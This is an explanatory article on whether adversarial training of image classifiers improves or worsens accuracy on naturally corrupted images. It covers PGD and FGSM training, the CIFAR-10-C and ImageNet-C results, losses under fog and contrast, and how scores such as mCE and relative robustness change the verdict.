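# Whether adversarial training helps or hurts robustness to natural corruptions

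## Adversarial training and common corruptions: what each one is

Adversarial training trains a machine-learning model on inputs that an algorithm has altered, within a small limit, to make the model fail. It is a defense against adversarial examples, which are inputs, usually images, that look unchanged to a person but that the model misclassifies. Models also make errors because of common corruptions, which are ordinary kinds of damage to a photograph, such as sensor noise, blur, fog, low contrast and JPEG compression. Nobody chooses these corruptions to fool a particular model, and they usually change the image far more than an attacker would. Since a standard test for common corruptions appeared in 2019, researchers have disagreed about whether adversarial training also makes models more accurate on corrupted images.

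### The training objective

An image classifier is a function that uses adjustable numbers, called weights (θ), to turn an image x into a probability for each possible label. A loss function L(θ, x, y) measures how badly those probabilities fit the correct label y. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to y, so it is near zero for a confident correct answer and large for a confident wrong one. Standard training adjusts the weights to minimize the average loss over the training images. The model's clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images it classifies correctly.

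This average takes no account of images that lie right next to a training image without being in the training set. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote down an objective that does. They define a perturbation set S, containing every change δ that a simulated attacker may add to an image, and replace the loss at the image itself with the highest loss anywhere in that set:

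$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\,\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

The symbol E stands for the average over images and labels from the data distribution D. The inner maximization attacks the current model by holding the weights fixed and searching for the most damaging δ for each image. The outer minimization adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. Training alternates between the two on every batch, so the attack always targets the latest weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this alternation for smooth functions. It shows that the ordinary gradient of the loss, taken at the exact worst δ, gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. The theorem does not strictly apply in practice, because real networks are not smooth everywhere and real attacks find only an approximate worst case, but Mądry and colleagues found that the worst-case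 loss still fell steadily during training.

If training makes that loss small for every δ in S, no attack within S can succeed, but the objective gives no guarantee for changes outside S.

### Norms and the radius

S is nearly always a ball around the image, meaning all changes whose size is at most some radius ε. A color image is a list of numbers, three per pixel, which researchers usually scale to run from 0 to 1. Image files typically store each number as one of 256 levels, so the smallest step is 1/255. The ℓ∞ norm of a perturbation is the largest change to any single number. The ℓ2 norm is its ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

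Most work uses a few conventional radii. The *RobustBench* leaderboard (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) sets ε to 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, and to 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet, a dataset of larger photographs in a thousand classes. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) still uses the CIFAR-10 values, testing its models at 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 128/255 (about 0.5) in ℓ2.

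A CIFAR-10 image has 32 by 32 pixels with three color values each, for a total of 3,072 numbers. An ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 lets an attacker change every number by up to eight levels at once. Changing them all by the maximum gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 8/255 × √3072, or about 1.74. An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 allows only about 2.3 levels per number when the change is spread evenly, but it also lets an attacker change a single number by half its full range, which the ℓ∞ limit forbids.

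### Finding the worst perturbation

Solving the inner problem exactly is not feasible for networks of useful size, so training relies on approximations that follow the gradient. The cheapest comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, and takes one step:

$$\delta = \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

The sign of the gradient shows whether raising or lowering each number in the image increases the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every number by ε, the maximum allowed, in the direction that increases the loss. Goodfellow and his coauthors used a linear model to explain why such tiny changes do so much damage. With n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, the perturbation shifts the output by εmn, so the shift grows with the number of inputs even though no single input changes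 by more than ε.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the move in smaller steps:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$$

α is the step size, and Π moves the image back to the nearest allowed point if a step leaves the ball. In ℓ∞, Π clips each number to within ε of its original value. In ℓ2, it shortens the perturbation to length ε, and each step uses the gradient scaled to a fixed length instead of its signs. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues started from a random point in the ball and took seven steps of two pixel levels each, within a radius of eight. Recent work has barely changed these settings. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), for example, uses the same radius and seven steps of size ε/5. To check that PGD was not missing much worse perturbations, Mądry's group restarted it 100,000 times on individual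 images. The runs ended at many different points but with very similar losses, which suggests that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better.

One-step adversarial training takes roughly twice the computation of standard training, and each further PGD step adds another forward and backward pass through the network. At larger radii, a network trained with the one-step method can learn to resist only one-step perturbations and still have no robustness to PGD. For that reason, Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, used one step for small radii but ten PGD steps at 8/255 and 10/255.

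Adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images even when it makes a network more robust to attack. The wide network that Mądry's group used on CIFAR-10 reached a clean accuracy of 95.2% with standard training and 87.3% with adversarial training. With adversarial training, its adversarial accuracy (the share of test images it classified correctly under attack) was 45.8% against 20 steps of PGD. Two more recent methods compared in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) show a similar pattern on a smaller network and against a stronger set of attacks, with clean accuracies of 82 to 83% and adversarial accuracies of about 51%. Raising the training radius to 10/255 partway through training lowers their clean accuracy by three to five points and raises their adversarial accuracy by less than half a point.

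### CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C

Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced the standard tests for common corruptions in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). They wrote algorithms for 15 corruptions in four groups, each at five levels of severity, and applied all 75 combinations to the ImageNet validation images to make ImageNet-C. CIFAR-10-C applies the same corruptions to the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. According to its dataset page, *CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P* (2019), each corruption's file contains the whole test set at each severity, ordered from 1 to 5, for a total of 750,000 images across the 15 corruptions. Some of the algorithms include randomness, so no two images have the same fog. Corruption accuracy is the plain average over all corruptions and severities, though some papers report rescaled error scores instead.

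The table lists the corruptions with the average ℓ2 distance between clean and corrupted CIFAR-10 images, as Kireev and colleagues measured it.

| Group | Corruption | What it imitates | ℓ2 distance, severity 1 | ℓ2 distance, severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise | Low light | 2.19 | 5.34 |
| Noise | Shot noise | The discrete nature of light | 1.67 | 5.13 |
| Noise | Impulse noise | Bit errors | 3.08 | 8.20 |
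| Blur | Defocus blur | An out-of-focus lens | 0.43 | 2.98 |
| Blur | Glass blur | Frosted glass | 4.70 | 6.28 |
| Blur | Motion blur | A fast-moving camera | 2.40 | 4.97 |
| Blur | Zoom blur | A camera rushing toward the object | 3.04 | 5.40 |
| Weather | Snow | Falling snow | 2.92 | 12.17 |
| Weather | Frost | Ice crystals on a lens or window | 6.86 | 10.26 |
| Weather | Fog | Fog | 2.81 | 10.20 |
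| Weather | Brightness | Changing daylight | 2.26 | 12.95 |
| Digital | Contrast | Lighting conditions | 2.80 | 9.51 |
| Digital | Elastic transformation | Stretching of small regions | 7.37 | 4.76 |
| Digital | Pixelation | An enlarged low-resolution image | 1.25 | 3.04 |
| Digital | JPEG compression | Lossy file compression | 1.59 | 2.38 |

The distance a corruption moves an image poorly predicts how much it lowers accuracy. Brightness and fog move an image by similar amounts, but fog lowers accuracy much more. For elastic transformations, the ℓ2 distance from the original image decreases as severity rises.

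File format also affects measured accuracy. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved ImageNet-C as lightly compressed JPEGs, so an image with Gaussian noise also carries slight compression damage. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that one ImageNet network was 57% accurate on the most severe Gaussian noise when it was applied in memory and 10% accurate on the published files, so results on the two versions are not comparable.

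Researchers using the benchmark should not train on the test corruptions. The benchmark is meant to measure how well a model handles corruptions it has not seen, and a model trained on the test corruptions would look more robust than it is. Researchers may train with other distortions, cropping and mirroring, and Hendrycks and Dietterich supply four extra corruptions (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) for tuning. The rule draws on older experiments in which networks trained on some distortions did no better on others, a finding that *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations* (2025) still cites. But in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) point out that some of those experiments used far stronger noise than theirs, and report that training with well-tuned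 noise does improve robustness to unseen corruptions.

The method they tuned, Gaussian augmentation, is the usual point of comparison for adversarial training. It adds an independent random value, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, to every number in a training image, clips the result to the valid range and keeps the label. The objective is the one above with an average over δ in place of the maximum:

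$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim N(0,\,\sigma^2 I)}\left[L(\theta,\, \mathrm{clip}(x+\delta),\, y)\right]$$

Ford and colleagues add Gaussian noise to every training image and draw σ at random between zero and an upper limit. Rusak and colleagues leave half of each batch clean, to protect clean accuracy, and take σ from a short list modeled on the noise in ImageNet-C. Gaussian noise is one of the 15 test corruptions, so the method arguably conflicts with the rule against training on them. Ford's group left that corruption out of its overall scores. Kireev's group considers this insufficient, because the training also affects the other noise corruptions, and shows the method's results for illustration only.

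### Worst case and average case

Adversarial robustness is a worst-case property. A test image counts toward adversarial accuracy only if the model classifies it correctly under every perturbation in a set. Corruption robustness is an average, so a model that classifies one of two foggy images correctly scores 50%. Corruption accuracy is also much easier to measure, because the images are fixed and one only has to count the errors. Nobody can check every perturbation in the set, so a published adversarial accuracy is only an upper bound, and it drops when someone finds a better attack. Croce and colleagues use AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks, to keep these bounds comparable.

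Training on random noise does little to protect a network against worst-case perturbations within the same radius. Goodfellow and colleagues showed this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.25. A network without adversarial training misclassified 89.4% of one-step adversarial examples, and adversarial training cut that to 17.9%. Training with random noise within the same radius left the error at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise.

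Most common corruptions change an image far more than adversarial perturbations do, but they aren't chosen to cause errors. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 has an ℓ2 length of about 0.1 × √3072, or 5.5, on a CIFAR-10 image, which is eleven times the common training radius of 0.5. Of the 75 combinations of corruption and severity in CIFAR-10-C, only the mildest defocus blur has an average length below 0.5. Length alone exaggerates the gap, because random noise spreads over 3,072 dimensions and its typical component along any one of them is just 0.1, whereas an attacker puts the whole perturbation into the most harmful direction. Ford's group calculates that if a linear classifier errs on 1% of the noisy copies of an image at σ = 0.1, there must be an error only 0.23 away from the clean image.

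That is one reason to expect adversarial training to help. If it pushes errors further away from each clean image, random noise should reach them less often, and a model whose output changes more smoothly around each image might also withstand blur or compression better. But adversarial training could also hurt. A model that loses eight points of clean accuracy starts every corruption test from a lower baseline. Fog and contrast changes affect large regions of the picture together, and hardly resemble the pixel-by-pixel patterns that PGD finds. A model that has learned not to react to small differences in pixel values might also miss the faint outlines in a washed-out photograph. Rusak and colleagues found no agreement in the early literature in 2020, and neither did Kireev and colleagues a year later.

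## Which corruptions improve and which get worse

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training makes a network far more accurate on noisy or pixelated images but far less accurate on images with heavy fog or very low contrast. The first adversarially trained networks tested on ImageNet did worse than normally trained ones on most corruptions and classified almost no foggy images correctly.

### Gains and losses on CIFAR-10

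Ford and colleagues measured accuracy on each corruption separately for the two CIFAR-10 networks published by Mądry's group, one with standard training and one with adversarial training. For comparison, they trained their own networks with Gaussian augmentation. They expected adversarial training to help, at least against random noise.

As expected, adversarial training helped with noise. It raised accuracy on shot noise, averaged over the five severities, from 59.3% with standard training to 82.8%. The results for blur were more mixed. Adversarial training raised accuracy on glass blur from 51.1% to 80.2% and on Gaussian blur from 75.3% to 82.1%, but slightly lowered it on defocus blur and motion blur.

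Adversarial training made the network much less accurate under severe fog and contrast corruption. At the mildest level of either corruption, the adversarially trained network trailed the standard one by about eight points, roughly the same gap as on clean images. The gap grew to 12 points for contrast and 15 for fog at severity 3, and to 30 and 32 points at severity 5, the highest level. At severity 5, the standard network classified 85.7% of images correctly under contrast corruption and 76.6% under fog, while the adversarially trained network classified 55.3% and 44.2%.

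Gaussian augmentation has the same weakness, but more severely. A network trained with σ of up to 0.1 had 19.4% accuracy on the most severe contrast corruption and 38.0% on the most severe fog. Ford's group pointed out that testing only with small perturbations or random noise would not have revealed these failures, and recommended also testing new defenses on a broad set of corruptions.

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) made a similar comparison in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, again using Gaussian augmentation with σ of up to 0.1. The table gives their results as percentages, averaged over the five severities and sorted by the change from standard to adversarial training. Both papers include speckle noise and Gaussian blur, two of the benchmark's extra corruptions, and leave out Gaussian noise and frost.

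| Corruption | Standard | Gaussian augmentation | Adversarial | Change, standard to adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 80.5 | 80.2 | +23.4 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 | 82.8 | +15.0 |
| Impulse noise | 54.3 | 83.1 | 68.8 | +14.5 |
| Pixelation | 73.2 | 89.8 | 85.3 | +12.1 |
| Speckle noise | 70.4 | 91.7 | 81.8 | +11.4 |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7 | 79.1 | 82.1 | +9.4 |
| JPEG compression | 80.1 | 90.8 | 85.4 | +5.3 |
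| Zoom blur | 80.5 | 81.6 | 82.8 | +2.3 |
| Motion blur | 80.8 | 77.2 | 80.5 | −0.3 |
| Defocus blur | 84.6 | 83.7 | 83.6 | −1.0 |
| Snow | 85.1 | 88.4 | 82.6 | −2.5 |
| Elastic transformation | 86.0 | 84.3 | 81.8 | −4.3 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 77.0 | −5.3 |
| Brightness | 94.9 | 92.4 | 87.1 | −7.9 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 72.6 | −17.3 |
| *Clean images* | 96.3 | 93.7 | 87.3 | −9.0 |

(Changes are differences between the unrounded accuracies.)

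Adversarial training improves accuracy on eight corruptions and reduces it on seven. The largest gains come where the standard network is weakest, so adversarial training also evens out accuracy across corruptions. The standard network's accuracy ranges from 54% to 95%, while the adversarially trained network's stays between 80% and 88% on all but three corruptions (impulse noise, fog and contrast).

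Several of the losses come mostly from the adversarially trained network's lower accuracy on clean images. It scores 7.9 points below the standard network on brightness, but it was already 9.0 points behind on clean images, and brightness changes lower its own accuracy by only 0.2 points. Snow and elastic transformations also lower its accuracy less than they lower the standard network's. Fog, however, lowers the standard network's accuracy by 6.3 points and the adversarially trained network's by 14.6, so adversarial training has made the network more sensitive to fog.

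Contrast is harder to judge from this table because the standard network's scores differ between the two papers. It averages 82.3% on contrast in Yin and colleagues' results and 92.2% in Ford and colleagues', while the adversarially trained network averages 77.0% in both. The loss is therefore about five points in the first paper and fifteen in the second, and the two sets of contrast figures are not comparable. The fog averages in the two papers agree to within half a point.

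Gaussian augmentation does better than adversarial training on pixelation, JPEG compression and every kind of noise. Adversarial training is ahead by three points on motion blur and Gaussian blur, and by 20 points on contrast.

Even the gains on noise depend on the dataset. Ford and colleagues also tested a network that Mądry's group had adversarially trained on MNIST. Under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, its accuracy was 78.2%, against 96.9% for a standard network. Under pepper noise, which overwrites random pixels, it was 27.5%, against 81.4%. The network had learned to resist the attacks it trained on without becoming more stable in general. MNIST images are almost entirely black and white, so a network can resist small ℓ∞ perturbations by rounding each pixel to one or the other. Rounding fails when a larger change carries a pixel past the threshold.

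### Public robust models on ImageNet

Ford's group could not repeat the adversarial comparison on ImageNet because nobody had yet released an ImageNet model that was robust to strong attacks. By 2020 such models existed, and Rusak and colleagues tested three of them on ImageNet-C. The first was a ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer image classifier. The second was a deeper ResNet-152 with extra layers meant to remove noise from its internal signals. The third was an AlexNet, an older and much less accurate network, trained with universal adversarial training, which uses a single perturbation that causes errors on many images instead of finding a new one for each image.

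Each cell in the table gives accuracy in percent for the standard network and then for the adversarially trained one.

| Corruption | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 | AlexNet (universal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 29.3 → 20.5 | 35.7 → 35.2 | 11.4 → 20.1 |
| Shot noise | 27.0 → 19.1 | 34.3 → 34.4 | 10.6 → 19.1 |
| Impulse noise | 23.8 → 12.4 | 29.6 → 24.8 | 7.7 → 16.2 |
| Defocus blur | 38.7 → 21.4 | 45.1 → 22.1 | 18.0 → 13.1 |
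| Glass blur | 26.8 → 30.8 | 32.8 → 31.7 | 17.4 → 21.6 |
| Motion blur | 38.7 → 30.4 | 48.4 → 30.9 | 21.4 → 19.7 |
| Zoom blur | 36.2 → 31.4 | 40.5 → 32.0 | 20.2 → 19.2 |
| Snow | 32.5 → 24.4 | 38.7 → 42.0 | 13.3 → 13.8 |
| Frost | 38.1 → 25.6 | 43.9 → 40.4 | 17.3 → 18.3 |
| Fog | 45.8 → 5.8 | 49.1 → 4.6 | 18.1 → 4.3 |
| Brightness | 68.0 → 51.1 | 71.2 → 58.8 | 43.5 → 36.5 |
| Contrast | 39.1 → 7.8 | 42.8 → 9.3 | 14.7 → 4.8 |
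| Elastic transformation | 45.2 → 45.4 | 51.1 → 47.2 | 35.4 → 36.8 |
| Pixelation | 44.8 → 53.4 | 50.5 → 54.1 | 28.2 → 42.3 |
| JPEG compression | 53.4 → 56.3 | 60.5 → 58.0 | 39.4 → 47.1 |

The largest losses are again in fog and contrast, and they are much larger than on CIFAR-10. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 averages 5.8% accuracy in fog over the five severities, so its accuracy in the mildest fog is at most 29%, even if it gets every image wrong at the other four. On CIFAR-10, the mildest fog did almost no extra harm. Pixelation improves for all three networks, as it did on CIFAR-10.

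Adversarial training, however, no longer clearly helps with noise. The ResNet-50 loses between 8 and 11 points on the three noise corruptions, and the ResNet-152 either stays level or loses a few points. This is partly because adversarial training lowers clean accuracy more on ImageNet. Rusak's group measured a clean accuracy of 60.5% for the adversarially trained ResNet-50, almost 15 points below a standard one. It loses less than that on noise, so the training may still make the network less sensitive to noise, but not by enough to offset the lower clean accuracy. The losses on fog and contrast, 40 and 31 points, are far too large for the drop in clean accuracy to explain.

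Rusak and colleagues used the published ImageNet-C files, whose light JPEG compression can hide this kind of loss. In Ford and colleagues' ImageNet tests, Gaussian augmentation lowered accuracy in the most severe fog from 51.0% to 39.6% on uncompressed images, but only from 42.9% to 40.3% on the compressed files. The accuracy of the adversarially trained networks falls too far for compression to hide.

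### How the negative view spread

The adversarially trained ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 were each about ten points less accurate on ImageNet-C overall than their standard counterparts. Rusak and colleagues concluded that robustness to adversarial perturbations does not imply robustness to common corruptions. They found the same tendency on MNIST-C, a corrupted version of MNIST.

Evidence that adversarial training helps was limited. The CIFAR-10 gains came from small images and one published network. Hendrycks and Dietterich reported an improvement on a reduced version of ImageNet, but they used a variant called adversarial logit pairing, which other researchers later found did not make networks more robust to attack. Another group found that adversarial training on 100 ImageNet classes helped against elastic distortions and JPEG compression. Rusak's group found that the ResNet-152 did slightly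 worse on both corruptions and treated the two results as contradictory. But the experiments measured different things, because the earlier one used an attacker to choose the most harmful distortions, while ImageNet-C applies them without regard to the model.

According to Kireev and colleagues, most of the literature by 2021 held that adversarial training reduces corruption robustness or at least does not improve it. They attribute this view to earlier papers that tested public robust models without adjusting the radius for corruptions. The developers had chosen that radius to resist attacks, and a much smaller one gives better average results. The negative finding holds for the models that Rusak and colleagues tested, but it does not show how well adversarial training can work when the goal is corruption accuracy.

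### Fog and contrast in later models

Tuning the radius does not remove the fog and contrast losses. Kireev and colleagues trained a smaller network on CIFAR-10 with the ℓ2 radius that gave the best corruption accuracy. Its average accuracy rose in all four groups of corruptions, but its accuracy on fog (in the weather group) and contrast (in the digital group) was still lower than with standard training, as it was for the other training methods they compared. The averages for those two groups rose because other corruptions in them improved by more. On ImageNet, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) likewise reports that networks trained against PGD lose robustness to contrast changes.

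Network design does not seem to be the cause either. *Robust NAS under adversarial training* (2024) evaluated 6,466 adversarially trained network designs on CIFAR-10-C as part of a benchmark for neural architecture search, the automated search for better designs. At severity 5, the networks were no longer robust to fog and contrast. Designs with higher adversarial accuracy also tended to do better on severe corruptions other than contrast, so choosing the design that best resists attacks is a poor way to find one that handles low-contrast images. The benchmark shows that low accuracy in severe fog and contrast is common among adversarially trained networks, but it has no standard versions of the same designs, so it cannot show how much of the problem comes from the training. Severe fog also lowers the accuracy of standard networks.

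It is still unclear which corruptions the newest methods handle better and which they handle worse, partly because averages can hide the differences. *Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025) reports that its variant of adversarial training beats ordinary adversarial training by 0.57 points on CIFAR-10-C and does better at every severity. Each of those figures is an average over 19 corruptions, the usual 15 and the four extra ones. An average gain of a little over half a point on the other 18 would cancel out a ten-point drop in accuracy on fog.

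## How the choice of score changes the verdict

The same test results can suggest that adversarial training helps or hurts robustness to common corruptions, depending on how researchers combine them into one score. In the CIFAR-10 comparison by Yin and colleagues, adversarial training raised corruption accuracy from 77.3% to 81.0%, but it also raised the mean corruption error (mCE) from 100 to 108 (lower is better). Adversarial training looks best when the score is the drop from clean accuracy to corruption accuracy, which shrank by 12.7 points, from 19.0 to 6.3. But 9.0 of those points came from a fall in clean accuracy, from 96.3% to 87.3%, and only 3.7 came from the rise in corruption accuracy.

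### The scores

Suppose a benchmark has K corruptions at S severities. A network f has accuracy A_{k,s}(f) on corruption k at severity s, and error E_{k,s}(f) = 1 − A_{k,s}(f). Corruption accuracy is then:

$$A_{\text{corr}}(f) = \frac{1}{KS}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{s=1}^{S} A_{k,s}(f)$$

Every test image counts equally, so a point lost on fog cancels a point gained on noise.

Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted to allow for some corruptions being harder than others, since fog often hides an object more than a change in brightness does. Their mCE divides a network's error on each corruption by the error of a baseline network f₀ and then averages the ratios:

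$$\text{mCE}(f) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\sum_{s} E_{k,s}(f)}{\sum_{s} E_{k,s}(f_0)}$$

Papers usually multiply the result by 100, so the baseline scores 100. The usual baseline for ImageNet-C is AlexNet, but Yin and colleagues used their own standard network.

A network with many errors on clean images gets a poor mCE even if corruption does it little further harm. Relative mCE therefore subtracts the clean error first:

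$$\text{relative mCE}(f) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\sum_{s} \left(E_{k,s}(f) - E_{\text{clean}}(f)\right)}{\sum_{s} \left(E_{k,s}(f_0) - E_{\text{clean}}(f_0)\right)}$$

The two scores can also rank standard networks differently. ResNet-50 has a much better mCE than AlexNet (76.7 versus 100) but a worse relative mCE (105.0 versus 100). Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that newer networks did better on corrupted images mainly because they were more accurate in general.

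Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2020), in *Addressing Neural Network Robustness with Mixup and Targeted Labeling Adversarial Training*, use a simpler relative score, the ratio of corrupted to clean accuracy. They calculate it for each corruption, and its average over a benchmark is:

$$R(f) = \frac{A_{\text{corr}}(f)}{A_{\text{clean}}(f)}$$

The table compares four of Yin and colleagues' networks. One uses AutoAugment, a mixture of image transformations that an algorithm selected to raise clean accuracy. The last three columns are calculated from the published accuracies.

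| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Corruption accuracy (%) | mCE | Drop (points) | Accuracy ratio | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.3 | 77.3 | 100 | 19.0 | 0.80 | 100 |
| Adversarial | 87.3 | 81.0 | 108 | 6.3 | 0.93 | 44 |
| Gaussian augmentation | 93.7 | 82.9 | 98 | 10.8 | 0.89 | 85 |
| AutoAugment | 96.9 | 86.1 | 64 | 10.8 | 0.89 | 58 |

### Why mCE gets worse when accuracy improves

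Adversarial training raised the error on fog from 10.03% to 27.37% and lowered the error on shot noise from 32.27% to 17.25%. In percentage points, the loss of 17.3 and the gain of 15.0 nearly cancel. For mCE, the calculation is:

$$\text{fog: } \frac{27.37}{10.03} = 2.73 \qquad\qquad \text{shot noise: } \frac{17.25}{32.27} = 0.53$$

A ratio of 1 means no change. The ratio is 1.73 above 1 for fog and 0.47 below 1 for shot noise, so the loss on fog counts almost four times as much as the gain on shot noise. An improvement can lower a ratio by at most 1, because error cannot fall below zero, but the ratio can rise by much more than that when the baseline error is small.

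Brightness has a similar effect. Adversarial training raised the error on brightened images from 5.1% to 13.0%, a ratio of 2.55, even though the adversarially trained network's error on clean images is almost as high. Leaving out either fog or brightness would bring that network's mCE below 100.

Hendrycks and Dietterich write that "any baseline will do", even one that is always wrong, but in this example the winner depends on the baseline. With a baseline that is always wrong, mCE is the average error, and the adversarially trained network wins by 19 to 23. With the adversarially trained network as the baseline, the standard network scores 120. Each network looks worse when the other is the baseline.

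The choice of score matters less on ImageNet-C, because AlexNet makes many errors on every corruption. Rusak and colleagues report AlexNet errors ranging from 57% on brightness to 92% on impulse noise, so an extra point of error on brightness counts 1.6 times as much as one on impulse noise. With Yin and colleagues' standard network as the baseline, an extra point on brightness counts nine times as much.

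A low baseline error also makes mCE sensitive to the choice of standard network. On the contrast corruption, Ford and colleagues' standard network was about ten points more accurate than Yin and colleagues'. Using the higher accuracy would raise the adversarially trained network's mCE from 108 to 119, but would raise the standard network's average accuracy across corruptions by only 0.7 points.

mCE can still be a reasonable score. For a camera that often works in fog, nearly tripling the errors there may matter more than halving them in noise. But the network makes 16% fewer errors over the whole benchmark, so its mCE of 108 does not mean that it makes 8% more.

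### Why relative scores can reward a poor network

A classifier that ignores the image gets a perfect result on every relative score. If it labels every CIFAR-10 image "cat", it is right on 10% of clean images and 10% of corrupted ones. Its drop is zero, its accuracy ratio is 1 and its relative mCE is zero. Laugros and colleagues give a similar example, an untrained network with random outputs, and say they compare ratios only between networks with similar clean accuracy.

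Relative scores can also mislead about useful networks. In the table, adversarial training ranks above AutoAugment on all three relative scores, although the AutoAugment network is more accurate on clean images, on the corruptions overall and on ten of the 15 corruptions.

*A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models* (Feuer, Joshi and Hegde, 2022) uses the ratio to score public ImageNet networks. On artificial changes to images, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 with 44.3% clean accuracy gets a ratio of 0.65, while a standard ResNet-34 with 73.3% clean accuracy gets 0.47. Yet the ResNet-34 is more accurate on all three test sets behind that score. Its accuracy is 42.4% against the ResNet-50's 39.5% on ImageNet-C with the corruptions applied in memory, 39.6% against 35.9% on the published ImageNet-C files, and 21.7% against 10.5% on Stylized-ImageNet, which repaints photographs in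 other styles. To avoid this problem, the paper also requires high clean accuracy before it calls a network robust.

### Comparing networks with the same clean accuracy

Relative scores are useful because a network that is more accurate on clean images usually does better on corrupted ones too. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* gives the example of one network whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% on a changed test set and another whose accuracy falls from 90% to 76%. The second is slightly more accurate on the changed images, but only because its original accuracy was much higher.

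The paper's solution is to compare each network with standard networks of the same clean accuracy. It defines effective robustness as:

$$\rho(f) = A_{\text{shift}}(f) - \beta\left(A_{\text{clean}}(f)\right)$$

A_shift is accuracy on the changed test set, and β(x) is the accuracy expected on that set from a standard network with clean accuracy x, based on a trend fitted to 78 standard ImageNet networks.

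Using the drop or the ratio as the score replaces that measured trend with a guess. Using the drop means assuming that every standard network loses the same 19.0 points, so one with a clean accuracy of 87.3% would have a corruption accuracy of 68.3%. Using the ratio means assuming that they all keep the same share of their accuracy, which gives 70.0%. The adversarially trained network's corruption accuracy of 81.0% is far above both. But Yin and colleagues tested only one standard network, so their results are not enough to test either guess.

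A method can have positive effective robustness and still be useless, if it lowers accuracy on both test sets. The paper therefore also measures the plain change in accuracy on the changed test set when a method is added to a network f to produce f′:

$$\tau(f') = A_{\text{shift}}(f') - A_{\text{shift}}(f)$$

Relative robustness compares a network with the standard network it would replace, and is unrelated to relative mCE. In the CIFAR-10 example it is +3.7 points. A useful method needs both positive relative robustness and positive effective robustness, which compares the network with standard networks of equal clean accuracy. Adversarial training does not always achieve both. On a test of consistency between neighboring video frames, adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points, but the average relative robustness for adversarially trained ResNet-50s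 was −8.5 points.

Researchers can avoid most of these difficulties by comparing networks with similar clean accuracy. Kireev and colleagues came close by using a small perturbation radius. On CIFAR-10, standard training gave 95.1% clean accuracy and 74.6% corruption accuracy, while ℓ∞ adversarial training gave 93.3% and 82.7%. Corruption accuracy, the drop and the ratio all favor adversarial training, and lower clean accuracy cannot explain the eight-point gain in corruption accuracy. The gain was much smaller on 100 classes of ImageNet, where ℓ2 adversarial training changed clean accuracy from 86.6% to 86.3% and corruption accuracy from 47.5% to 48.4%.

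### How the mix of corruptions affects the average

Any average also depends on which corruptions the benchmark includes. In *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019) built their own set of ten changes to ImageNet photographs. They found that training on one kind of noise helped with other kinds, and the same was true of blur, so they kept only one of each. They added rotations, shifts, flips and partly hidden objects, which ImageNet-C lacks.

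The average accuracy ratio was 0.85 for the standard network and 0.84 or 0.85 for four adversarially trained ones, and the paper concluded that the two kinds of robustness are independent. The individual ratios do not support that conclusion, because adversarial training had large effects that happened to cancel out in the average. With PGD training, the ratio rose from 0.81 to 0.95 on Gaussian noise and from 0.78 to 0.94 on blur, but fell from 0.87 to 0.75 on contrast and from 0.94 to 0.87 on brightness.

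The noise and blur results would not cancel in a benchmark with a different mix of corruptions. ImageNet-C has three kinds of noise and four kinds of blur. If the noise result were counted three times and the blur result four times, the standard network would average 0.83 and the PGD-trained one 0.88.

### Corruptions applied in memory and saved as JPEGs

The file format can change a result as much as the choice of score does. Ford and colleagues trained an Inception v3 network with Gaussian augmentation, and its accuracy on severe Gaussian noise fell from 57% on images in memory to 10% on the published JPEG files. People can hardly see the difference between the two versions of the images. On one noisy picture, the network's prediction changed from "space shuttle", with 99% confidence, to "submarine".

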